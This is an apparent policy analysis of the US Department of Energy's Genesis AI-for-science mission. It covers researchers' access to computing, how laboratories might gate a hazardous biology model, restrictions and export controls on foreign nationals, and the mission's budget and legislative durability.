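Gil wants to give "enough compute to the whole community" so that only imagination and ability limit scientists, MeriTalk reported. Oak Ridge opened Lux, the first major new machine for the Genesis mission, in November 2026. About half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year will go to the mission and the rest to the chip company AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Split evenly, the mission's share would give each of its 297 projects about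 5,900 node-hours, roughly 1 per cent of a typical INCITE award. Lux's nodes are newer, and Genesis teams can use other machines too, but even the funded teams still have limited computing.

The platform's staff have described a narrower audience than Gil did. In April, *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)* (Bard, 2026) presented the platform as a service for "DOE scientists and collaborating teams".

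### What a researcher outside a funded team can use

A university scientist without a Genesis award can't use the cloud's gateway to commercial models, but can download Genesis Agent Skills, which is guidance for AI coding assistants. The scientist can also apply for supercomputer time and run any model whose weights are public. The main obstacle is the wait. A scientist who had a new idea in late November 2026 had already missed INCITE's deadline for 2027 and would have to wait until January 2028 if the next round keeps to the same dates. ALCC is quicker. Its last deadline was 26 January 2026, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, and if awards began on 1 July, as they did the year before, applicants waited 156 days from the deadline.

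Perlmutter has its own yearly call for proposals. In the last published round, proposals had to support the Office of Science's mission, and first use came 107 days after the deadline (NERSC, 2025). Nuclear engineers can also use Idaho National Laboratory's computing centre, which became a user facility in November 2026 and is free for researchers, according to The Vanguard USA's *INL Computing Facility Is First DOE-NE HPC User Facility* (2026).

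The directors of the Oak Ridge and Argonne centres accept requests for small jobs at any time. Outside the DOE, the ACCESS programme offers free time on computers funded by the National Science Foundation. According to ACCESS's *For Researchers*, a first allocation can take as little as one or two business days.

All these routes supply machines, but the best models are mostly commercial. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier computing and model access cost more than a single research leader can afford. A university scientist with a DOE early-career award, for example, gets about $175,000 a year to cover all research expenses. Fleming and colleagues want particle theorists to obtain and share access as a community. They point to USQCD, an organisation through which American physicists who simulate quarks have shared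 hardware and software for over two decades. This could work well for a field whose members know each other and whose questions are harmless.

### One request to a hazardous model

Suppose a virologist at a state university wants to plan next year's influenza vaccine. She needs to know which of 5,000 possible mutations would help the virus escape the antibodies people already have. A laboratory has a model that can predict this. Each prediction takes ten seconds on one node, so the job needs about 14 node-hours.

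If the model is at an Office of Science laboratory, a researcher with a small job could not get time through INCITE, because applicants must show that they need a huge computer. She would instead ask the centre's director for discretionary time and might have an account within a few weeks. Her job would then finish in less than a day.

If the model is on a classified network at an NNSA laboratory, a civilian researcher first has to find a project there that requires her, because the DOE does not clear people speculatively. A Top Secret clearance, which is comparable to the DOE's, takes about seven months on average. She would then travel to a secure site to run the job, and someone would have to review the results before she could take them home. At five minutes per answer, one reviewer would need about ten weeks to check 5,000 answers, though an expert could probably check a table of scores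 much faster. If a cleared employee ran the job for her, she would not need a clearance, but the results would still have to be reviewed.

| | Office of Science laboratory | NNSA laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before the first question | Probably a few weeks | About seven months, after she finds a sponsor |
| Who reviews her request | The computing centre's staff | A federal official and a manager at the laboratory |
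| What they judge | The science and the software | Her trustworthiness and her need for access |
| Who checks the answers | Nobody, unless the laboratory adds a filter | A reviewer looking for classified information |
| Who judges whether the answers could help start an epidemic | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |

A team with a large project that needs INCITE waits about 200 days from the application deadline to the start of its award, almost as long as the average clearance takes. But once the team has an account, it can run new jobs for a year without asking anyone to release each result.

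### Merit and misuse

Neither laboratory has anyone whose job is to consider how the virologist's results could be misused. Peer reviewers are poorly placed to do it. They read a proposal months before the team uses the model, and they may know nothing about people who join the team later. They also judge whether the predictions would be accurate and important, and dangerous predictions can meet both criteria.

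The computing centres monitor projects after the award. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, an ALCC project that had used less than 10 per cent of its time by 1 November 2026 would lose a quarter of the unused balance. This stops teams from hoarding time but does not check what they use it for.

Reviewers also put more effort into requests for more machine time. A galaxy simulation that needs a million node-hours gets four months of scrutiny, while the virologist's job is too small to justify more than a quick look. This is a sensible way to ration computers but a bad way to control a hazardous model, because the most dangerous job may be one of the smallest.

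User facilities give researchers free time on the condition that they publish, because everyone can benefit from the results. But nobody should publish a ranked list of mutations that help a virus spread. Under the usual rules, researchers who don't publish must treat the work as proprietary and pay for it, which makes little sense for public health research. A laboratory with a hazardous model would need a third category for work that is free but stays partly unpublished.

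It would also need a second review by people who know both biology and how it can be misused. They could check applicants' identities, limit the questions a team may ask and decide which results must stay private. This review would take the least work after the merit review, when most applications have been rejected. Two experts spending ten hours each on every one of the 278 winners of the first Genesis call would have needed about 5,600 hours in total, or three people working full time for a year. The actual total would be lower because projects on fusion or chip design don't need a biologist. Someone would still have to check samples of the questions later, because an approved team's intentions can change.

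### Does laboratory custody shut civilians out?

Critics can argue that laboratory custody would mean very little civilian access, and they are largely right about the NNSA's classified machines, since every user needs a clearance and the laboratories do not invite the public to apply for clearances. Venado's open research, for example, had to move elsewhere. Mitchell Wood, a materials scientist at the NNSA's own Sandia laboratory, won time for 2026 on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, which are outside the NNSA, to study radiation-resistant alloys. An NNSA laboratory could put a model on an unclassified computer such as Livermore's Tuolumne, but the model would then lose the protection of the classified network, which was the main reason to choose that laboratory.

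The claim is much weaker for Office of Science machines, which civilians already use for ambitious biological AI. For 2026, INCITE awarded 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to a team developing foundation models for drugs that target RNA. The team's leader is at Sorbonne University in Paris, and several of his colleagues work for a company, Qubit Pharmaceuticals (INCITE, 2026). A team led from the University of Chicago received 550,000 node-hours on the same machine to design new proteins from instructions in ordinary language.

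Access to a hazardous model would probably be more restricted than these examples suggest. The laboratories admit people freely because most of the work is harmless, and they would presumably become stricter if one leaked answer could contribute to an epidemic. They also have limited capacity. INCITE and ALCC together support about 130 projects a year, whereas a company can open an account for a new customer in minutes. But a company might also restrict its most dangerous model, so the difference in access between a cautious laboratory and a cautious company could be small.

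### Two tiers of access

A laboratory could offer two versions of the model. Anyone with an approved project could use the open version, which might be trained without data on viruses that infect people or might block questions about them. A smaller group could use the full version on an isolated machine after a background check. Because a virus model is not automatically classified, these users would not necessarily need a Q clearance. A check like the one for a Secret clearance, which takes about three months, might be enough.

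Most researchers would lose little under this two-tier system. The Department of Energy (2026) lists a Genesis project at Rice University that will use isoprenoids, a large family of natural chemicals, to study how single mutations affect proteins. The open version would probably serve that team well. The virologist would have to use the restricted version because the open one lacks the predictions she needs. Much of the delay would therefore fall on vaccine researchers, who have some of the best reasons to use the model.

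The laboratory would have to test and update both versions and change how people use its computers. On Frontier, researchers normally run their own software and can copy their own files, so a team with the open model's weights could copy them elsewhere and train the missing knowledge back in. To prevent this, the laboratory could keep the weights hidden and let researchers query the model only through a gateway. Scientists who wanted to adapt the model to their own data, as the Oak Ridge team did with its image model for pennycress leaves, would then need laboratory staff to do it for them.

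Officials who decide which version a project needs will also tend to be too cautious. They would take the blame if someone misused an answer from the open version, but hardly anyone would notice a vaccine that arrived a few months late. It would help to set a deadline for each decision, allow appeals, and publish how many projects go to each tier and how long they wait.

The delay would do most harm at the start of an epidemic, when many virologists would need the full version at once. A laboratory could avoid the delay by vetting a few hundred virologists in advance. The DOE's ban on speculative clearances would prevent advance vetting for a classified network, but the ban would not have to apply to an unclassified restricted tier.

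## Restrictions on foreign nationals and their cost to science

The virologist planning next year's influenza vaccine faces further obstacles if she is a Chinese citizen on a visa. The law bars her from most of a weapons laboratory, and an Office of Science laboratory must put her through government checks before giving her access. The government intends these rules to keep research from rival states, but they also delay or exclude scientists whose work would benefit the United States.

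### The ban at the weapons laboratories

The strictest rule comes from Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 and took effect on 15 April 2025. Under 10 U.S.C. § 6222, the DOE may not admit citizens or agents of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran to the non-public parts of any facility that directly supports the NNSA's mission. The ban covers much of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, as well as nuclear weapons plants and sites that work on naval reactors. A similar ban was already in the U.S. Code when Congress passed the next year's defence act, which moved it to a different title, although The Washington Times (2025) described such restrictions as new.

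The Secretary of Energy can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days before the visit that it serves national security, that the visitor will see no classified information, that other agencies have been consulted about the risks, and that a background review found no hidden link to a foreign military or intelligence service.

The ban exempts US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) and international nuclear inspectors, as well as parts of a site that do no work for the NNSA. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) gives the example of the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser for fusion research. The facility serves both weapons work and basic science, so the DOE may divide it into areas with different rules. An AI model that serves both kinds of work from one set of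 weights is harder to divide.

### Checks at all 17 laboratories

The Office of Science laboratories have no general ban on these nationalities. They follow the Department of Energy (DOE) order *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), which the department revised on 31 March. The order applies to foreign citizens seeking access to a laboratory's sites, unclassified information or technology. A US citizen must approve each request and record it in a central database. Approval lasts up to two years for people from countries on the DOE's sensitive list and for anyone working in a more restricted area or on a sensitive subject, and up to four years for everyone else.

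The DOE's list of sensitive countries has several tiers. Young (2025), in *Updated DOE Requirements for Jefferson Lab Access by Certain Foreign Nationals*, names Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Syria, Belarus, Russia and China as state sponsors of terrorism or "countries of risk". People from these countries must pass an indices check, a search of FBI and intelligence records, before they arrive. Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory in Virginia, used to allow seven days for this vetting and now allows 45. In 2025 the DOE put South Korea, an American ally, in the list's lowest tier.

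For a citizen of a country of risk, the laboratory must also check the topic against the DOE's Science and Technology Risk Matrix, which identifies restricted research areas. If the topic is restricted, the laboratory must explain how the person's access benefits the United States, and an Under Secretary or a deputy decides whether to approve it.

People doing research under a user agreement at an Office of Science user facility are exempt from this review by topic. The exemption is sensible for a Chinese astrophysicist who simulates galaxies on Frontier, but it leaves a gap for a hazardous model. The virologist would arrive as a user of the computing centre, so the indices check would screen her for past crime or espionage, but no one would review whether the subject itself is too sensitive.

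The checks also take longer than Congress wanted. In the statute, Congress expressed the view that background reviews for the weapons laboratories should take no more than 15 days. Berkeley Lab (2026) asks for 60 days' notice on requests for people from sensitive countries and cannot speed them up. An on-site job interview counts as a visit, approval at Berkeley does not carry over to other laboratories, and foreign employees go through the review again every two years. A manager who wants to hire a Chinese machine-learning engineer may have to interview by video and then wait about two months for the engineer to start.

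### Remote users and deemed exports

Scientists can query a model from anywhere, so rules on receiving information matter more than rules on entering buildings. The ban at the weapons laboratories covers physical admission, so by itself it would not stop a Chinese citizen in Chicago from logging in to an unclassified model at Livermore. The DOE's order does cover remote access, because it applies to information and technology as well as sites. Berkeley requires remote employees to pass the same reviews, but how it treats other off-site users depends on the systems and information they use.

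Export law also covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations call this a deemed export and treat it as an export to that person's own country. An engineer in Illinois who explains a controlled manufacturing process to a Russian colleague may therefore need the same licence as if she had sent the instructions to Moscow. The regulations do not count permanent residents or recognised refugees as foreign persons.

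Basic research that scientists intend to publish is generally exempt from export controls, which is why universities can work with foreign students on most subjects. A hazardous model fits this exemption badly because the laboratory would not publish the model's most dangerous answers. If the subject is controlled, withholding results for safety could turn a foreign collaborator's ordinary access into a deemed export. The DOE's order has a similar exemption for information that is already public or that scientists have documented they will publish.

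Export law may also treat copying a model differently from querying it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The Commerce Department has generally not treated using software on someone else's server as exporting it, though a model's answer could still contain controlled technology, such as details of how to produce a pathogen.

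The table compares the rules with the GATE Act, a bill that would ban several nationalities from all the laboratories.

| | Weapons-laboratory ban | DOE access order | Export regulations | GATE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | In force | Proposed |
| Laboratories | Three NNSA laboratories, plus weapons plants and naval reactor sites | All 17 | Any organisation | All 17 |
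| Countries | China, Russia, North Korea, Iran | All, with stricter checks for some | Depends on the technology | The same four and Cuba |
| Green-card holders | Exempt | Count as foreign | Exempt | Exempt |
| Remote access | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered if the user receives controlled technology | Covered |

### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the U.S. government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The restrictions on Mythos 5 lasted a few weeks.

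Export controls restrict what foreigners receive, but this shutdown cut off Americans too. Anthropic probably had little choice, because a company that sells accounts online usually does not know its customers' citizenship, and a business customer may not know the citizenship of every employee with a login. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough if the controls also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, as the rule on deemed exports does.

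The controls also seem to have gone further than controls on remotely used software usually do. The order led Anthropic to cut off customers who only send questions to its models, so it presumably covered use of the models as well as copies of them. If the government can restrict a company's model this way, it could do the same to a laboratory's.

A laboratory would be better prepared in one respect, because it already collects the citizenship of its foreign users and could close their accounts while keeping the model running for Americans. But this helps only with a model the laboratory runs itself. Researchers who use a commercial model through the American Science Cloud's gateway would lose access along with the company's other customers.

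Closing the foreign accounts would still disrupt many teams. The INCITE project on drugs that target RNA, for example, has a leader in Paris. If a similar order covered a model his team used on Aurora, he would have to stop using it, and an American colleague might need a licence to send him some of its output. The laboratory would also have to check its own staff, because a foreign system administrator might be able to copy the model's weights.

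### How many people the rules affect

The best publicly available numbers come from politicians who want tighter restrictions, although they cite DOE data for several of the numbers. Those for fiscal 2025 come from a letter by Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton in EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*. Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) gives totals for earlier years.

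| Period | Group | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | Foreign citizens with access, all countries | About 40,000 |
| Fiscal 2023 | Citizens of China and Russia with access | More than 8,000 |
| September 2021 to August 2024 | Visits by Chinese nationals | 28,028 |
| September 2021 to August 2024 | Visits by Russian nationals | 1,608 |
| September 2021 to August 2024 | Visits by Iranian nationals | 304 |
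| Fiscal 2025 | Chinese short-term visitors | About 1,900 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Chinese researchers on long-term assignments | About 1,300 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Chinese employees | About 2,100 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Uses of user facilities by Chinese nationals, on site or remote | More than 5,000 |

These rows count different things. The last counts occasions, so a student who logged in to three facilities might appear three times. The Free Beacon describes the three-year totals both as trips and as people, but trips seems more likely. The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reports that about 3,200 Chinese nationals, excluding permanent residents, received approval in fiscal 2024. Visitors and researchers on assignments in fiscal 2025 also total about 3,200, which suggests little change if both years used the same categories.

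The 2,100 Chinese employees are about 2 per cent of the roughly 100,000 people who work for the DOE's operating contractors. The totals do not show which laboratories they work at or what they can see. In their letter, Lee and Cotton ask the DOE how many have access to export-controlled technology. The American Institute of Physics noted that many of the 2023 visits were presumably to user facilities, where much of the work is published.

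A ban would probably affect AI more than most fields, since nearly two thirds of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's data earned their first degree abroad. The country of a first degree roughly indicates where someone grew up, but not their current citizenship, which is what these rules depend on.

### Proposals for a wider ban

Senators have tried since 2024 to extend the ban to every laboratory. Marco Rubio, then vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the extension for the fiscal 2025 defence act, but Congress adopted only the version for weapons sites. The DOE told AIP that the wider ban would have "a significant impact on our national laboratories". The Biden administration also opposed a narrower House proposal for weapons sites, arguing that existing screening already checked for threats (ExchangeMonitor, *White House says proposed NDAA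 restriction on nuclear site visitors*, 2024).

Senator Cotton and five colleagues introduced the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (GATE Act) in the U.S. Senate in March 2025. It would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the premises, information and technology of all 17 national laboratories, and would end access that the laboratories had already approved. The ban would therefore also apply to citizens of those countries who use a laboratory's model remotely.

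The Secretary of Energy could waive the ban for a person if the benefits outweighed the risks, after consulting the DOE's intelligence office and a senior FBI official. Congress would have to receive the reasons within 30 days. If the Secretary spent an hour on each of the 1,300 Chinese researchers with long-term assignments, the waivers would take about 32 working weeks. But the laboratories would probably request waivers for only a few of them.

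The sponsors blame Democrats on the Senate energy committee for blocking the bill. Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on 13 August 2026. AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for that version and no action after its introduction.

In January 2026 a group of senators asked the Secretary to ban Chinese nationals by policy rather than wait for a law. According to Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026), they argued that Chinese scientists with access to the laboratories' work would pass what they knew to the Communist Party and so undermine the Genesis Mission. The DOE's March access order tightened the checks but did not include the ban.

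### The case for restrictions

The senators' argument is more about pressure from the Chinese state than the motives of individual scientists. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support intelligence work, and Beijing can threaten relatives who still live in China, so even an honest researcher might pass on information. The senators add that the DOE cannot properly vet thousands of people, particularly when China hides their links to the Communist Party.

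This is a serious argument, but it applies to more people than the GATE Act would cover. A green-card holder or naturalised American may have the same relatives in the same city but would keep access. The law also does not show how often Chinese intelligence makes such demands of scientists abroad, or how often they comply.

The best-known evidence of knowledge leaving a laboratory is *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by the private intelligence company Strider Technologies. It identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to support research programmes there. Fifteen had been permanent staff. Some of the returning scientists contributed to work on hypersonic missiles, ground-penetrating warheads and quieter submarines.

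The report does not prove that all these scientists took secrets. Most of what a researcher takes home is skill, which a government can't confiscate and the researcher may legally use. The case is still worrying because China's military benefited from people the American government had trained. But at least one of the scientists had held a Q clearance, which ordinarily requires US citizenship, so a ban on foreign nationals would not have kept that person out.

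Joint publications are weaker evidence. A House investigation in December 2025 found more than 4,000 papers that US-funded researchers had written with Chinese institutions, in fields including AI and quantum technology, according to the Tribune. Anyone can read a published paper, and the American authors learn from the collaboration too. It is harder to know whether the partners also shared code, unpublished data or practical tricks that never appear in a paper.

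### Studies of lost research

Much of the evidence on the harm to science comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Prosecutors charged some academics with hiding links to China. Several cases failed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the government dropped in January 2022.

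Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying again. But 89 per cent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

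These answers measure fear, and many people who think about leaving never do. Frightened scientists may also have been more willing to answer the survey. Xie and colleagues therefore also traced changes of address in published papers, and found a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States to China. The rise began before the China Initiative, so better jobs in China probably explain part of it.

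Other researchers have measured scientific output. For *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), Jia and colleagues studied more than 100,000 scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018. They compared scientists who had worked with partners in China with scientists who had worked with partners in other countries. If *C* is the average output of the first group and *D* that of the second, the estimated effect is

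(*C* after − *C* before) − (*D* after − *D* before).

Subtracting the second group's change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in funding. Jia and colleagues found that output fell for scientists with Chinese partners relative to the others, especially when influential papers counted for more. The pandemic is a problem for this method because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries did, which may have disrupted those partnerships more.

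Flynn and colleagues used similar comparisons in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024). Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Anti-Chinese sentiment appeared to reduce the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States by 2 to 6 per cent.

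All three studies concern scientists in general or at universities, so they provide little direct evidence about the national laboratories. They also measure the effects of suspicion on people who could still do their jobs. If the 2,100 Chinese employees became 2 to 6 per cent less productive, the effect would be equivalent to losing about 40 to 130 people. The GATE Act would remove all those who had neither a green card nor a waiver. The laboratories could replace some of them, but would have to compete for AI specialists with companies that pay much more.

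Researchers could measure the effect of the April 2025 ban by comparing publications, recruitment and unfilled jobs at the three weapons laboratories with those at the Office of Science laboratories, before and after that date. The comparison would probably understate the harm from a ban at all 17 laboratories, because the weapons laboratories do less open research.

A laboratory could give foreign scientists partial access to an AI model by reserving the weights for a small, vetted group and letting most foreign scientists query the model through a gateway. This would hinder science much less than a ban. It would not be enough for a model whose individual answers are dangerous, but the laboratory would then have to check everyone who asked for those answers, since Americans could misuse them too.

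## Whether the arrangement survives elections and budgets

The rules on foreign scientists changed twice within a year, and the Genesis Mission could change just as quickly. Darío Gil, its director, calls it "a decade-long endeavor", according to FedScoop, so it would have to last until about 2035. A new President will take office in January 2029, another presidential term starts in 2033, and Congress decides its funding every year.

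### Six kinds of commitment

The table lists the main ways the US government can commit itself to a programme, roughly from the easiest to end to the hardest.

| Instrument | Who can end it | How fast | Genesis example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The President | In a day | The order of November 2025 |
| Agency plan | The Secretary of Energy | Weeks or months | The American Science Cloud |
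| Annual appropriation | Congress, by not renewing it | When the funding period ends | 2026 funding, extended to 11 December |
| Authorising statute | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Usually months or years | None for the whole mission |
| Long contract | The DOE, which must usually pay the supplier's costs | Months | The NNSA's cloud contract with Amazon |
| Built machine | The DOE, by switching it off | In a day, but at the loss of what it paid | The Lux supercomputer at Oak Ridge |

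President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it 448 days later, within hours of returning to office. A future President could do the same to the Genesis order without giving a reason.

An agency plan can outlast the order behind it, because it has staff and projects that a new Secretary may want to keep. But the department can reshape its plans without a new law. In 2026 the Office of Science announced the merger of its nuclear physics and high energy physics offices, AIP reported. Six of the office's advisory committees had been combined into one the year before.

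An appropriation should protect a programme until the money runs out, but the President can weaken that protection. Under a 1974 law, the President may withhold money for 45 days while asking Congress to cancel it. In a "pocket rescission", the request comes so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days end. Representative Rosa DeLauro and Senator Patty Murray, the Democrats in line to lead the two appropriations committees, consider this illegal, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Congress can also redirect money it has already appropriated. Its 2026 energy funding bill moved $5.164 billion of unspent infrastructure money to other DOE programmes, according to Mondaq's *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill* (2026).

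A statute is much harder to undo, since repeal usually takes 60 of the 100 Senate votes, a House majority and the President's signature. But Congress can authorise a programme by statute and still not fund it. A contract ranks high in the table because it is costly to break, although Congress can withhold money from a contract too.

A finished machine is cheap to keep compared with what it cost. El Capitan cost $600 million and draws about 30 megawatts. At seven cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost

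30,000 × 8,760 × $0.07 ≈ $18 million a year.

Staff and repairs add to the cost of running the system, but few officials would want to explain why they had switched it off. Aging hardware is a bigger threat. Oak Ridge retired its Summit supercomputer in 2024 after about six years, so Genesis would need to replace its machines at least once to last a decade.

### The 2027 budget

Congress has so far funded Genesis without accepting the administration's plan for it. Both chambers rejected the White House's $1.2 billion request for a new AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, FedScoop reports, but not the mission itself. The House Appropriations Committee would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, $125 million more than in 2026, and increase support for AI, including Genesis. Its chairman, Tom Cole, praised the mission when a subcommittee considered the bill in May, according to FASEB's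 *Washington Update*. The committee also asked for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, AGU (2026) reported.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft (2026), released on 12 November, recommends a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices. That is 39 per cent of the $1.2 billion request, but the difference does not measure a cut, because the request was for one new office and its supercomputers. The DOE could also spend less than the ceiling.

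None of this is law. By 30 November the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The DOE was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that kept funding at 2026 levels through 11 December. As of 3 December Congress had not agreed on what would follow. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap as apparently inevitable, and the White House suggested one that could last until 31 March.

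A stopgap would keep existing Genesis projects going. But stopgaps generally restrict new programmes unless Congress makes an exception, as Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) explains. The seven AI supercomputers the administration wants at Argonne and Oak Ridge would probably have to wait.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control on 3 January, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). Murray wants a stopgap into early 2027 to give the new majority more influence over the final bills (Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026)). Democrats will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass, so they will find it much easier to refuse Genesis new money than to rewrite its rules.

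They may try to do some of both. Zoe Lofgren, who is expected to lead the House Science Committee, wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. Her immediate complaint is that agencies have withheld science funds or moved them to favoured projects. Detailed instructions could protect Genesis from a later administration as well as restrict this one, but only if Congress puts them in the text of the law. The report accompanying the 2026 energy bill directed the DOE not to end awards just because its priorities had changed, but courts do not usually treat such reports as binding. Negotiators dropped similar protections that the Senate had put in an earlier version of the bill itself.

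### A law for Genesis

Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced the GENESIS Act in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) eight days after Trump signed the order. The bill would give the order "the force and effect of law". AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* lists two Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats. wtfvote.us' *GENESIS Act* lists no action after the bill's referral to the Science Committee on the day Kennedy introduced it. The bill will expire with the present Congress if it does not pass before 3 January.

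The bill would stop a later President from revoking the order without Congress, but it would also preserve the order's gaps, including its failure to make anyone responsible for refusing dangerous questions. Several of the order's deadlines have already passed, so Congress would have to decide what they now mean.

Gil told Axios that the mission needed more money and a bipartisan law to last (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). There seems to be no bipartisan bill for the mission as a whole, but members of both parties support related work at the DOE. Nuclear News' *Fusion office bill introduced in line with DOE reorganization plan* (2025) reports that Senators Alex Padilla, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, introduced a bill to write the department's new fusion office into law. Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to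 speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026) describes another, for a DOE pilot to collect and sequence genomes for medical research with AI. Lofgren expects agreement on AI to be harder than on fusion or quantum technology because AI has become more political.

The mission has a small basis in statute. The tax and spending law of July 2025 provided $150 million for AI partnerships between the laboratories and companies, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025), which is strongly critical of the administration. This was one-time funding, so it does not commit Congress to further support this decade.

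### The dispute over diverted research funds

Scientists worried about losing money to AI before Trump signed the Genesis order. When the DOE announced its AI and quantum office on 20 November 2025, observers told the journalist Adrian Cho that the department might carve it out of the Office of Science, and one said, "We can't abandon the rest of science."

The most specific accusation came from Almeida (2026) on the blog of Granted AI, a company that helps researchers find grants and write applications. He wrote that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their programme budgets for fiscal 2026 would fall by roughly a third, and that the DOE was moving the money to Genesis. Another post on the blog, *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, argues that Genesis has no new appropriations and draws on the existing Office of Science budget.

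According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds. A company blog is weak evidence against him, and the claim that Genesis received no new appropriations is at least partly wrong. When the DOE announced its first $320 million in awards, it attributed the money to the 2025 tax law and other appropriations (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025). The money also does not all have to come from the Office of Science, since the DOE lists six offices behind the $293 million call for projects.

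But new money does not rule out a squeeze on other research. Congress gave the Office of Science $8.4 billion for 2026, an increase of $160 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. If the tax law supplied $150 million of the first awards, regular funds supplied the other $170 million. Assume that the Office of Science paid all of this and the whole $293 million call in a single year, and that none of the work would have happened without Genesis. Other research would then have lost

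170 + 293 − 160 = $303 million,

or 3.6 per cent of the office's budget. The true figure is probably lower, because other offices shared the cost and the laboratories already had AI projects.

An average loss of 3.6 per cent could still include a disastrous cut to one field. The office spends much of its budget on running accelerators and other large facilities, so officials looking for quick savings would turn to research grants. Nuclear physics costs about $800 million a year. A third of that would be nearly as much as the entire Genesis call, so Almeida's figure is more plausible for research grants than for the whole programme. The DOE could largely settle the matter by publishing how much each field received in 2025 and 2026, with Genesis money shown separately.

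Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the more than $5 billion pledged to Genesis would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* therefore presents the pledge as a change in what the government funds. Defenders can argue that AI may help these agencies get more science from each dollar, but that gain has not yet been measured.

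The dispute matters for the mission's survival because researchers who lose grants complain to their members of Congress. A firm ceiling like the one in the Senate draft could help Genesis politically by assuring other scientists that the mission will not take their money.

### Six earlier programmes

The table compares six earlier federal programmes in computing, physics and AI. The third column shows how many new Presidents took office while each programme was running and did not immediately end it.

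| Programme and start | Legal basis | New Presidents survived | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile computing, 1995 | Defence act of 1993 and annual funding | Five | Still running |
| Exascale Computing Project, 2016 | Order of 2015, annual funding and a 2018 statute | Two | Finished in 2024 |
| Superconducting Super Collider, 1987 | Annual funding | Two | Congress cancelled it in 1993 |
| FASST, 2024 | DOE plan | None | Never got its own law; Genesis took over similar aims |
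| NAIRR pilot, 2024 | Order of 2023 and the National Science Foundation's existing powers | One | Still running |
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | Executive order | None | Trump revoked it in 2025 |

The Exascale Computing Project wrote software for Frontier and the other first machines able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The NAIRR pilot gives academic researchers computing time, data and AI models from federal agencies and companies. The Super Collider was a planned particle accelerator in a 54-mile (87-kilometre) ring-shaped tunnel under Texas.

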